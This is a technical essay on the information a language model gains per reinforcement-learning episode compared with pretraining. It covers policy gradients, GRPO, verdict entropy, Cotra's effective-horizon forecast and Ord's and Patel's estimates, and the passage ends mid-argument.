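# Information per episode and the cost of reinforcement learning on long tasks

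## What a model learns from one token and from one finished attempt

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a piece of text about three quarters of an English word long. Companies train these models in two broad phases. In pretraining, the network processes trillions of tokens of existing text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to predict each token from those before it. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks such as maths problems or software repairs, a program checks the results, and training makes the kind of attempt that succeeded more likely. The model before reinforcement learning is called the base model.

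In pretraining, a model gets a correction at every token. In the most common form of reinforcement learning, it gets one score per attempt, and an attempt may run to a million tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *bits per sample*, both argue that reinforcement learning yields very little information for the computing it uses. Ord estimates the shortfall at up to a factor of a million. If they are right, training on tasks that take a skilled person hours or days looks unpromising, because the attempts get longer but each still yields only one score.

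Whether the conclusion follows depends a good deal on what "information" means. There is a precise answer for the simplest kind of reinforcement learning.

### Predicting the next token

Patel uses the sentence "The sky is blue". The training program feeds the model "The sky is" and reads off the probability that the model gave to "blue". The loss for that token is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Over a text of N tokens the average is

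loss = −(1/N) · Σ log₂ P(token i | all tokens before i)

The program then computes the gradient of the loss, which lists how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same procedure to chosen example solutions.

With logarithms to base 2, this loss also measures information in bits. Information here means a reduction in uncertainty, and one bit is the amount gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of eight equally likely possibilities takes three such questions, because each answer halves the number of possibilities left, so it yields 3 bits, or −log₂(1/8). In general, seeing an outcome to which one had given probability p yields −log₂ p bits. A model that gave "blue" a probability of 0.001 per cent gains 16.6 bits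 from seeing it, while a model that gave it 50 per cent gains 1 bit.

Real figures lie between those two. Ord starts from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, which caps the information in one token at about 16 bits. A model that has learned how common each token is faces about 11 bits of uncertainty, and once pretraining is well under way, context reduces that to perhaps 3. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, puts the usual figure nearer 1 bit. Not all of this information is useful. As Patel points out, the right way to continue "Bob's favorite color is" depends on Bob, but training still pushes the model towards whatever somebody happened to write.

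### Learning from a verdict

An episode is one attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final result. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the episode without a correct text to imitate. A checker, such as a suite of software tests, then gives a single score at the end, called the outcome reward, which is often just 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Training aims to raise the pass rate p, the probability that the current model succeeds at a given task in one episode.

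Raising it takes a trick, because a test suite has no slope for a gradient to follow. Write P(τ) for the probability that the model produces episode τ and R(τ) for the reward. The expected reward is the sum of P(τ)·R(τ) over all possible episodes. Only P depends on the weights, and calculus gives ∇P = P·∇log P, so

∇(expected reward) = Σ P(τ) · R(τ) · ∇log P(τ) = average of R(τ) · ∇log P(τ) over the model's own episodes

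We can compute the right-hand side without knowing how the checker works. The training program samples some episodes, computes the weight change that would make each one more likely, and multiplies that change by the episode's reward.

One more simplification matters later. As Lambert shows in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, the logarithm of P(τ) splits into a sum over the tokens that the model wrote and a sum over whatever the environment sent back, such as search results or the output of a command. The environment's behaviour does not depend on the model's weights, so its terms have a gradient of zero and drop out. What remains is the policy gradient:

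policy gradient = average of A · Σ ∇log P(token t | everything before t), with t running over the model's own tokens

Here the advantage A, which is the reward minus a baseline, replaces the raw reward. Subtracting the baseline reduces the noise in the gradient without changing its average direction. Without A, the formula is the same as the pretraining gradient. Davis and Recht (2025) emphasize this resemblance in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, where they say that most reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning on examples the model wrote itself.

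The usual baseline is the average reward across a group of attempts at the same task. This is the central idea of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method developed by DeepSeek. Many later systems adopted variants of it. Suppose a model tries eight times to fix the same bug and the tests pass twice. The average reward is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each failure gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The update makes every token of the two successes somewhat more likely in its context, and every token of the six failures somewhat less likely.

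GRPO in its original form also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Here that is 0.43, and the advantages become 1.73 and −0.58. Had only one attempt passed, its advantage would have been 2.65, so the division gives extra weight to a rare success. Lambert describes a variant that drops the division, on the ground that it favours tasks the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails, and notes the price: a lone success on a hard task may be just the thing one wants to weight heavily. (If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing.)

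Methods like GRPO give every token in an attempt the same advantage, so they don't assign credit within it. A 40,000-token attempt may fail because of a single command, but all the other tokens get the same negative advantage. The model still learns because sensible steps appear more often in successes than in failures, and over enough episodes the errors in credit roughly cancel. Generating 40,000 tokens also takes more hardware time than reading them, because the model must produce them one after another. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that memory bandwidth limits the speed of generation.

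### How many bits a verdict holds

Before the checker runs, the chance of a pass is p. A pass then yields −log₂ p bits and a fail yields −log₂(1−p). Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average information in one verdict, the binary entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

Patel sets this beside −log₂ p, the information a model would get from seeing the correct answer outright.

| Pass rate p | Bits from seeing the correct answer, −log₂ p | Average bits from a pass-or-fail verdict, H(p) | Episodes needed per bit |
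|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.011 | 88 |

The harder a task is for the model, the more information a correct answer would give it, and the less a pass/fail verdict gives it on average. At a pass rate of 0.001, a thousand episodes produce on average one pass, which provides 10 bits, and 999 failures, which provide 0.0014 bits each. Most of the information therefore comes from the one success, even though nearly all the computing went into the failures.

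An episode therefore yields at most one bit, and only when the pass rate is 50 per cent. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arrives at the same 50 per cent by other routes. One is to count the pairs of a success and a failure that can be compared within a group of attempts. A group of eight has 16 such pairs when four attempts pass and only seven when one does. Entropy falls as steeply above 50 per cent as below it, so a model that passes 99.9 per cent of the time also gets 0.011 bits per episode. Ord remarks in a footnote that this could be a problem for anyone who wants to train a competent model into a very reliable one.

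The middle column of the table fits a task with one short right answer, but it is harder to interpret for a long worked solution. A solution of 2,000 tokens holds perhaps a few thousand bits by the next-token count, but a large share of them concern how the solver phrased things. A smaller number of bits help with solving the task, and nobody knows how to measure that number well.

*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a post on a personal blog, tests the contrast by training a tiny network to memorise one number between 1 and N. When the network saw the number, it needed two episodes, whatever N was. When it was told only whether its guess was right or wrong, it needed 19 episodes for N = 10, 129 for N = 100 and 599 for N = 500. The entropy formula roughly predicts the gap at N = 100. A guess with a one in a hundred chance of being right brings 0.08 bits,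 and the number itself holds log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, so the predicted gap is 82 times and the measured gap is 65. The post instead counts 1 bit per guess, which would predict a gap of only about seven times. This toy experiment is weak evidence about language models, especially as the same author's runs on an actual language model failed to converge in 117 cases out of 120.

### Why billions of gradient entries do not help

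One might object that a policy-gradient step must contain more than one bit of information, because it changes billions of weights, each by its own amount, and the pattern of changes depends on every token of the episode.

The gradient ∇log P(τ) has billions of entries, but almost none of the information in it is new. Suppose a second laboratory has an identical copy of the model and the same random numbers for sampling from it. For a task that the model solves by writing alone, that laboratory could reproduce the episode word for word and compute the whole gradient without contacting the first laboratory. It would lack only the single bit that records whether the attempt succeeded, and with that bit it could make exactly the same update.

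The general principle is the data-processing inequality: no computation on a signal can add information about where the signal came from. Thinking Machines apply it to the policy gradient as follows. Let R be the unknown reward function, in other words what counts as success. Let S be the direction ∇log P(τ), A the advantage and G the update, so that G = S·A. Write I(X; Y) for mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about Y that comes from learning X. Then, given the model and its training history,

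I(G; R) ≤ I((S, A); R) = I(A; R | S) ≤ H(A)

G is the product of S and A, so it cannot hold more information about R than the pair does. S holds none, because it comes from text the model wrote before any checking took place. Any information about R must therefore come from the advantage A, which cannot carry more than its own entropy. If A can take B distinct values, the limit is log₂ B bits, regardless of model size or episode length.

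Groups of attempts raise the total, but by less than one might think. Among K attempts, anywhere from 0 to K can pass, so the number of passes carries at most log₂(K+1) bits, or 3.2 bits for eight attempts. The update also depends on *which* attempts passed, and a full list of eight verdicts can carry up to 8 bits if the verdicts are independent. Often they are not. Suppose eight attempts at a maths problem with a single right answer produce three different answers. At most one is right, so there are only four possible lists of verdicts (one for each answer being right, and one in which every attempt is wrong), and the list carries at most 2 bits. On problems of this kind, log₂(K+1) caps the information in the whole list as well as the count, because K attempts can produce at most K different answers.

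These limits apply to what the model can learn about the task, not to how much its behaviour can change, since one bit is enough to choose between two well-practised habits. Bits also differ in usefulness. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that a verdict is entirely about what the trainer wants, while most of the information in ordinary text is about other things and acts as noise when the goal is to improve at the task. Ord and Patel both concede a version of this. A ratio of bits therefore does not by itself give a ratio of costs.

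### What the model sees along the way

The second laboratory could reproduce the episode because it contained only the model's own text. This is not true of episodes from agents, which are models that act through tools. An agent repairing a program runs commands, and the terminal returns file listings, error messages and test results. The model did not write these observations and could not have predicted all of them. Some bear directly on whether the attempt succeeds. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) stresses that many environments return text explaining why an attempt failed, while the standard methods learn only from the score. If a test result appears halfway through, it may reveal the outcome early, in which case S contains information about R and the inequality above no longer applies as it stands.

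*Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) used 50,000 recorded terminal sessions totalling 0.71 billion tokens. Observations made up about 45 per cent of those tokens, or some 6,400 per session. Even at 1 bit per token, which is only a guess for terminal output, a session's observations would hold thousands of bits, compared with at most one in its verdict.

A plain policy gradient does not train on observation tokens, because the environment's terms drop out when the gradient is derived. In practice, programmers enforce this with a mask, a string of ones and zeros that removes those tokens from the loss. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports that without the mask, the gradient spikes whenever the environment emits something unexpected. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which concerns agents that query databases, adds that a model trained on the returned rows would learn to memorize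 a particular database.

The observations stay in the context, so the model's next command can depend on them, and so they influence what training reinforces. If the agent reads that a file is missing, corrects the path and goes on to pass, the correction becomes more likely after similar messages. But this depends on the attempt's final result, and when the advantage is zero, the message has no effect on the weights.

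For this reason Thinking Machines limit the claim of one bit per episode to policy gradients. An algorithm that also learned to predict its observations, and so built a model of its environment, could in principle learn much more from an episode. Patel makes the comparison with people, saying that an entrepreneur whose company fails learns far more than the fact that it failed.

Such a prediction loss is easy to add. *ECHO* (2026) keeps the policy gradient on the model's own tokens and puts an ordinary next-token loss on the observations, using the same pass through the network. Zhang and colleagues trained the same starting models with and without this loss and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Adding the loss raised first-attempt success from 5.6 to 5.9 per cent for a model with 4 billion weights, which is within the noise, and lowered it from 12.3 to 9.6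 per cent for one with 8 billion. When the larger model had sixteen tries at each task, the loss raised its success rate slightly, from 23.6 to 25.8 per cent.

Training on observations worked better in the supervised fine-tuning that came before reinforcement learning. The smaller model ended at 7.2 per cent on the first attempt instead of 5.6, and the larger one again did slightly worse on the first attempt but better over sixteen attempts. These results come from single training recipes on small models, with a light weight on the added loss, and better ways of using observations may well exist. Still, thousands of additional bits per episode improved results very little here. Most of what a terminal prints is probably of little use to an agent.

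## The 2020 forecast that multiplied training cost by task length

The worry about long tasks is older than today's reinforcement learning on language models. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra tried to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. By this she meant AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much computing it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when somebody could afford it. The anchors are comparisons with biology, chiefly with the computing done by a human brain. Her median date was about 2050.

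The length of the task enters as a multiplier on the whole training bill. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty.

### Effective horizon length

The effective horizon length is the amount of experience a model must go through, on average, before an engineer can tell with a given level of confidence whether a small change to the model helped or hurt. Cotra measures it in subjective seconds. According to a summary of the report by the research group Epoch AI, a subjective second is the time a model takes to get through as much material as a person does in one second, which for reading is three or four words.

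A model that predicts text has a horizon of about one second because it is scored on every token, while a model that plays a whole game and then learns only who won has a much longer one. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes Cotra's list of other things that lengthen the horizon, including noisy feedback, luck in the outcome, and rare situations that matter a lot.

The horizon can therefore be much shorter than the task. A customer-service call lasts several minutes, but to handle one, a model mostly has to learn to produce sensible English, and it gets feedback on that at every token. Cotra also cites OpenAI's system for the video game Dota. Matches lasted about 20 minutes, but the system became very strong with a horizon of about two minutes because its fast combat made up for its mediocre strategy.

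### The formula

Cotra counts computing in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Her formula is

training compute = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, P is the number of parameters (weights), and K·P^α is the number of data points that training needs. Cotra's central value for the exponent α is 0.8, so doubling the size of the model multiplies the data requirement by about 1.7. That value was a compromise between learning theory, which suggested 1, and the experiments then available, whose results ranged from 0.37 to 1.39.

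The number of data points does not depend on H, so an hour-long episode counts as one data point, just as a second's worth of text does. The formula thus assumes that a model learns no more from a long episode than from a short one, but that each episode requires compute in proportion to its length, which is the cost argument in its simplest form.

The report's example is a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. Cotra guesses that this would take something between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. With K at 1,700, such a model needs 1,700 × (3×10⁹)^0.8, or about 65 billion data points. The rows below differ only in horizon.

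| Horizon | Tokens at human reading speed | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 5 | 6.5×10²¹ | $65,000 |
| 1 hour | 17,000 | 2.3×10²⁵ | $230 million |
| 1 year | 150 million | 2.0×10²⁹ | $2 trillion |

The middle row is Cotra's example, which she rounds to $200 million. (Her printed calculation has 10¹¹ as the parameter count, but the result matches 3 billion.) She thought nobody had built such a model because it would be worth too little to justify the price. In the last row, training the same small model takes 65 billion separate years of experience.

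### Three guesses at the horizon

For transformative AI, Cotra assumed a far larger model that uses about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and has about 3×10¹⁴ parameters. She then split the possible horizons into three ranges and gave each a probability.

| Case | Range of horizons | Median horizon | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
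| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ | 15% |

(Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights for short and long horizons.) The remaining 35 per cent went to other comparisons, such as the computing done by all animal brains over evolution, and to the chance that every estimate was too low. One of those comparisons, with a weight of 10 per cent, also assumes horizons of a year or more, but with only as many model parameters as the human genome has bytes.

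Cotra considered a horizon of a year because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and the training methods of 2020 were nowhere near that. GPT-3, then the leading language model, had trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person at almost any job. She suspected that training would have to select for the ability to learn, much as evolution did. Finding out which of two models is better at learning a profession may require letting both try for months.

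Cotra took the long case as a cautious default and gave several reasons why the true horizon might be shorter. People can reward a step that looks promising without waiting for its consequences. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Some skills carry over from short tasks to long ones, so a model that has grasped the rules of arithmetic on short sums can do longer sums. And the part of a skill that takes long experience to learn may be very simple. Cotra imagines a creature that must learn to walk with a complicated body, and then discover that walking left for 10,000 steps earns a reward. It needs many short episodes to learn to walk but only a few long ones to learn to keep going left, so the average horizon can stay close to the length of the short episodes.

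When training mixes long and short experience, H is the average horizon, which is very sensitive to the mix. If 1 per cent of the data must consist of year-long episodes, the average horizon is at least three and a half days. Cotra also tried a model in which a fixed share q of the data goes to the shortest timescale, the same share of what is left goes to the next, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 4.4 years with q at 0.2 and 15 minutes with q at 0.8, and nobody had a good way to measure q.

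### The reply that pretraining would do most of the work

Several researchers told Cotra that predicting what comes next would account for nearly all the cost of training. They thought a model would pick up most of its concepts and skills from cheap text, then need only a little practice on long tasks. This was the main reason she gave weight to the short case.

The reply holds only if training requires very few long episodes compared with the number of pretraining data points. Suppose a long episode takes ten million times as much compute as a pretraining data point, roughly the ratio of a few months to a second. A pretraining run with 10¹³ data points then takes as much compute as a million long episodes. If a million episodes are enough, adding them to pretraining at most doubles the total compute. If the long task requires 10¹³ episodes, they take ten million times as much compute as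 pretraining.

One participant in the forum discussion of the report tried to estimate the saving from pretraining. The calculation borrowed a formula, then newly published, from experiments in which models pretrained on ordinary text went on to learn computer code:

D_T = 19,000 · D_F^0.18 · N^0.38

D_F is the number of data points from the new task, N is the number of parameters, and D_T is the number of further data points that pretraining is worth. Take the compute used for the short-horizon pretraining run as one unit. Training on the long task from scratch uses 10¹³ data points, each needing ten million times as much compute, for a total of 10⁷ units. Under the formula, larger models gain more from pretraining, so the model size is chosen to minimize total compute. The resulting model is 1,163 times larger and needs 6×10⁵ units in total, about 17 times less than training from scratch.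 The calculation's author called it "super bogus" but took it as mild support for shorter horizons.

The saving comes from a mistake. A model 1,163 times larger takes 1,163 times more compute to run, and the calculation includes that increase for pretraining but not for the long episodes. With the correction, the long episodes alone take about 3×10⁸ units, about thirty times more than training from scratch. If the model stays at its original size, pretraining is worth about 1.3×10¹² of the 10¹³ data points under the formula, a saving of 13 per cent.

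This weakens the calculation more than it weakens the reply. The formula describes next-token training on code, with models far smaller than the one Cotra had in mind, and there is little reason to expect the same constants for learning from reward. The calculation also assumes that the long task would need 10¹³ data points without pretraining, which is the point in dispute. Later experience with reasoning models, which get most of their ability from pretraining, supports the reply much better than the formula does.

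Cotra later moved towards the short case. By 2022 she had brought her median forecast forward to about 2040, partly because she now thought that automating AI research would be enough to transform the world, and that a model might automate that research without first learning to learn as efficiently as a person.

### A price for the brute-force method

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defends the framework in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* but rejects its picture of how AI would come about. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will build transformative AI by blind trial and error on long tasks. He expects narrow systems to become useful, attract money and data, and gradually take on broader work, without one model ever learning the hardest tasks from scratch in a single training run.

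He treats the formula as an estimate of what the crudest method that might work would cost. If that method becomes affordable by some date, he would be surprised if nobody had found a method that works by then. On this basis he put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at about 50 per cent. He grants that computing power may not be the only obstacle, since training on a long task also requires a realistic environment and a way to judge the result, which may be hard to get.

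The formula can reasonably be used to set an upper limit on cost, but a high cost for brute force is not evidence that cleverer methods are expensive too. Karnofsky treats it as such evidence once, when he argues against putting the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 50 per cent. One of his reasons is that, if long-horizon tasks turn out to matter, there will barely be enough computing power by then for the training runs they require. That follows only if training on those tasks takes a full-length episode for every data point.

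### What the forecast got wrong

The blogger Scott Alexander reexamined the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) to find out which input was responsible for the error. By then its median of 2050 looked much too late, and most current forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

Spending was not. Cotra came close on how much companies would pay for training, and on how fast computing would get cheaper. Her large error concerned algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result. She assumed an improvement of about 30 per cent a year, and the actual figure was about 200 per cent. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She slowed that rate down, reasoning that researchers could not aim directly at a goal as vague as transformative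 AI. (She also said plainly that this was the part of the model she had studied least.)

Effective compute combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the methods. The forecast projected that it would grow 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times a year. Over five years, the forecast therefore underestimated growth by a factor of more than 200. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest comes from companies running each training job for longer, which the forecast left out. A later version of the model, with corrected growth rates, gives a forecast of 2030.

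Alexander concludes that the choice of horizon made little difference, because the extreme cases cancel out and the model gives nearly the same date using only horizons of hours to days. This is true of the weighted average, but it would not be true for someone who knew which case was right, since the short and long cases differ by a factor of ten million. That factor amounts to a delay of more than twelve years at the growth rate Cotra expected, and nearly seven at the faster rate.

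He also says that the evidence has ruled out a horizon of seconds, since models now complete tasks that take people hours. He relies on measurements by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate, whereas Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience behind each data point in training. AI Futures Project, which uses METR's measure in its own forecasts, notes in a footnote that the two definitions differ. In Cotra's short-horizon case, a model trained mostly on quick feedback could go on to do long and valuable work. So a model that completes an hour-long task is not evidence against that case, and is evidence for it if the model learned mainly from next-token prediction.

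The forecast's late date is therefore very weak evidence about whether it treated horizon correctly. The growth figures cannot settle the question either, because a way to learn long tasks with less compute could count as algorithmic progress or as a shorter horizon. Separating the two would require records of what models learned from long episodes and how much compute those episodes used, and hardly any such records existed for language models in 2020.

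## Ord's and Patel's calculations for reasoning models

In 2020 Cotra could only guess how much experience a model would need to learn a long task. By 2025 companies were training reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, and some of the token counts were public. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord used these counts to compare the information a model gets per token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. Patel added a second factor, the pass rate, which makes reinforcement learning compare even less favorably on hard tasks.

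### Pretraining at 3 bits per token

Ord estimates that pretraining provides about 3 bits of information per token for most of the run, well below his ceiling of 16. He checks this estimate against OpenAI's GPT-4, which has roughly 10¹² parameters and trained on roughly 10¹³ tokens. He counts the parameters as 3×10¹³ bits, which gives 3 bits of storage per token. The close match surprised him a little, because it would require the model to learn all the available information and store it without waste. He guesses that the waste in learning and the waste in storage roughly cancel.

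The match depends on counting about 30 bits per parameter, which is close to the space a parameter takes up in a computer's memory at full precision. A network can store much less than that. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data, which has no patterns, so a model can predict it only by memorizing it. Memorization levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines this with an earlier measurement and gives a range of 2 to 4. At 3.6 bits per parameter, GPT-4 has room for 0.36 bits per training token, about an eighth of what Ord's check needs. (The largest model Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters, so applying the figure to GPT-4 is an extrapolation.)

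Each token may still resolve three bits of uncertainty, but much of that uncertainty is about things no model could have predicted, such as Bob's favorite color. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) separate this randomness from the structure a model can learn. Their simplest estimate of the structure is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If the loss averages 0.1 bits above its final level over a run of 10¹³ tokens, the model has absorbed about 10¹² bits, or 0.1 bits per token, even though each token resolved 3 bits of uncertainty.

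Finzi and colleagues applied a stricter version of the method to web text, chess games and images, using models of up to 160 million parameters. Text contained the most structure, but structure was a tiny fraction of the total information in all three. So a model probably keeps only about a tenth of Ord's 3 bits from each token, and perhaps much less.

### Reinforcement learning at one bit per episode

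For reinforcement learning, Ord needs the length of an episode. Leading companies don't usually publish this, so he starts from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that wrote up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning. Its first version used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and a later version about 23,000. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable lower figure for early reasoning models. With at most one bit per episode, that gives less than 0.0001 bits per token.

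Agents need longer episodes. METR allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens, including both text it read and text it wrote, for each task in the HCAST suite. o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Ord doesn't know how much of the allowance o3 used or when more tokens stopped helping, so he guesses 1 million output tokens. An episode of that length gives less than one bit per million tokens.

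At 3 bits per token, pretraining therefore provides about 30,000 times as much information per token as the early reasoning episodes, and 3 million times as much as the agent episodes. Ord summarizes the difference as a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The lower end of that range corresponds to episodes of only about 300 tokens. If we instead count what GPT-4 could store, at 0.36 bits per token, the first two ratios fall to 3,600 and 360,000.

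The weakest inputs are the two episode lengths. One comes from a single company's model working on test problems, and the other is a guess about how much of its allowance a different model used. Ord also assumes a pass-or-fail reward and tasks that the model solves half the time. His figures describe only the longest episodes of a training run. He notes that companies train first on shorter episodes, which yield more bits per token.

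A ratio per token also differs slightly from a ratio per unit of compute. By the usual count, which Finzi and colleagues also use, training on a token takes about six operations per parameter and generating it with the model takes two. Reinforcement learning does both, so it takes about a third more operations per token than pretraining. The difference in hardware time is larger because generation is slow.

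### The pass rate as a second factor

Patel thinks the length of the episode is only half the problem. He writes

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

where a sample is one episode in reinforcement learning and one token in pretraining. Ord's calculation is about the first term, which shrinks as episodes get longer. The second term is the entropy H(p) of the verdict, which shrinks when the model nearly always fails or nearly always passes.

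Patel considers it very misleading to plot the second term against the pass rate on a linear scale. The term looks like a minor problem there, because a verdict carries at least half a bit for any pass rate between 11 and 89 per cent, which is 78 per cent of the axis. He reads the scaling laws of pretraining, which relate a model's performance to the compute used to train it, as implying that every tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes the same amount of compute. Going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 would then take as much compute as going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. So he plots the pass rate on a logarithmic scale, which gives each tenfold step the same width. The axis starts at 1 in 100,000, the pass rate of an untrained model guessing among 100,000 tokens, and ends at certainty. Pass rates that give at least half a bit per verdict take up only 18 per cent of this axis, all of it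 near the upper end.

Some of Patel's readers disputed the scale because they thought each increase in compute divides the error rate by a constant factor, rather than multiplying the pass rate by one. On a logarithmic axis of the error rate, going from 90 to 99 per cent correct covers the same distance as going from 0 to 90. If the axis ends at one error in 100,000, pass rates below 11 per cent occupy only 1 per cent of it. Verdicts are then informative almost from the start, and the long stretch with little information comes at the end, when the model hardly ever fails.

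A power law in the loss, the usual form of a scaling law, fits neither picture. For an answer one token long, the loss is −log p. Raising the pass rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 reduces the loss by a fifth, while raising it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 halves it. If halving the loss takes a thousand times as much compute, reducing it by a fifth takes only about nine times as much. Under this power law, a model needs less compute to get through the lowest pass rates than Patel's chart suggests. But his point about hard tasks holds without the chart, because a company that trains on a task its model almost never solves will get very little information from each verdict, however the model reached that pass rate.

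Low pass rates also make the gradient noisy, because most batches contain no success and an occasional batch contains one with a very large weight. Patel at first counted the many attempts needed to find a success as a further penalty, but he corrected his post after a reader pointed out that the entropy already accounts for them.

Zhu and colleagues' training runs give an idea of how much this factor slows training in practice. They trained two models on software repair, using batches of 64 tasks and a group of eight attempts at each task. In ordinary training, an average of only 26 of the 64 groups contained both a success and a failure for the smaller model, and 31 for the larger. The rest produced no gradient. Zhu and colleagues then moved lopsided groups towards a 50 per cent pass rate. When only one or two attempts had passed, they started new attempts partway along a successful one,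 and when six or seven had passed, partway along a failed one. The smaller model reached ordinary training's best score in 66 hours instead of 133, and the larger one in 173 instead of 268. Some of the time saved came from not having to generate the replayed part of each attempt.

A gain of that size is about what we would expect from the entropy, since a verdict at a pass rate of one in eight already holds 0.54 bits. In a further test on maths problems, adjusting only the hard tasks made training 1.13 times as fast, while adjusting both hard and easy tasks made it 1.92 times as fast. So most of the benefit came from tasks the model usually passed, which take up only a small part of Patel's axis. All of these comparisons are between single training runs. The method also needs at least one success in eight, so it doesn't help with a task that has a pass rate of 1 in 1,000.

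### A million tokens at a 1 per cent pass rate

Suppose an agent writes a million tokens per attempt and passes 1 per cent of the time. Each pass-or-fail result then provides 0.081 bits on average, so one bit takes 12.4 million tokens. Pretraining on the same number of tokens, at 3 bits per token, would provide 37 million bits, or 37 million times as much information. The length of the episode contributes a factor of 3 million to that ratio, and the low pass rate contributes a factor of 12.

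If the company trained in groups of eight, all eight attempts would fail in 92 per cent of groups (0.99⁸). It would need about 13 groups, or some 100 million tokens, for each group that produces any gradient.

The blogger Steve Newman extends the argument to month-long projects in *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*. He estimates that current training produces roughly one bit per attempted task, which is workable when tasks take seconds or minutes. If each task takes a month, he writes, one bit per month is "a slow way to make progress."

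A month of full-time work is about 160 hours. That corresponds to about 107 million tokens, under the rough assumptions that an hour and a half of human work corresponds to a million tokens and that tokens grow in proportion to time.

| Episode | Tokens written | Pass rate | Tokens per bit | Bits from pretraining on as many tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problem | 10,000 | 50% | 10,000 | 30,000 |
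| Task of 1.5 hours | 1 million | 50% | 1 million | 3 million |
| Task of 1.5 hours | 1 million | 1% | 12 million | 37 million |
| Project of a month | 107 million | 50% | 107 million | 320 million |
| Project of a month | 107 million | 1% | 1.3 billion | 4 billion |

The month in Newman's phrase is the time a person would need, so it overstates the wait for a model. At 100 tokens per second, a model would write 107 million tokens in about 12 days, and a company can run thousands of attempts at once. However, running more attempts in parallel doesn't shorten the wait for the first results. Zhu and colleagues' smaller model took 300 updates to reach its best score in ordinary training. At 12 days per update, that many would take about ten years. A company could overlap the rounds, but the model would then learn from attempts made by older versions of itself, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite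 Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes current methods as very sensitive to that. For very long tasks, elapsed time may therefore be a tighter limit than bits per unit of compute.

Newman thinks that the obvious alternative, dividing the project into subtasks and training on each separately, leaves out much of what makes a long project hard. A programmer who finishes one piece of a system also understands the rest better, and may have a doubt that eventually leads to a new design. An agent that handles only the subtask and then discards its memory never practises building on that understanding or those doubts.

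### Two counts that measure different things

Patel compares the information from the verdict, H(p), with the information from seeing the correct answer, −log₂ p. Several readers objected that these are different kinds of quantity. H(p) is an average over passing and failing, while −log₂ p is the information in one event, that the correct answer is the one to which the model gave probability p.

The objection is clearest for a question with only two possible answers. If the model's guess is marked wrong, the other answer must be right, so the verdict provides exactly as much information as the answer would. If the model gives its guess a probability of 90 per cent, either one provides 0.47 bits on average. Patel's formulas give 0.47 bits for the verdict and 0.15 for the answer. They therefore imply that the verdict provides more information than the answer itself, which is impossible.

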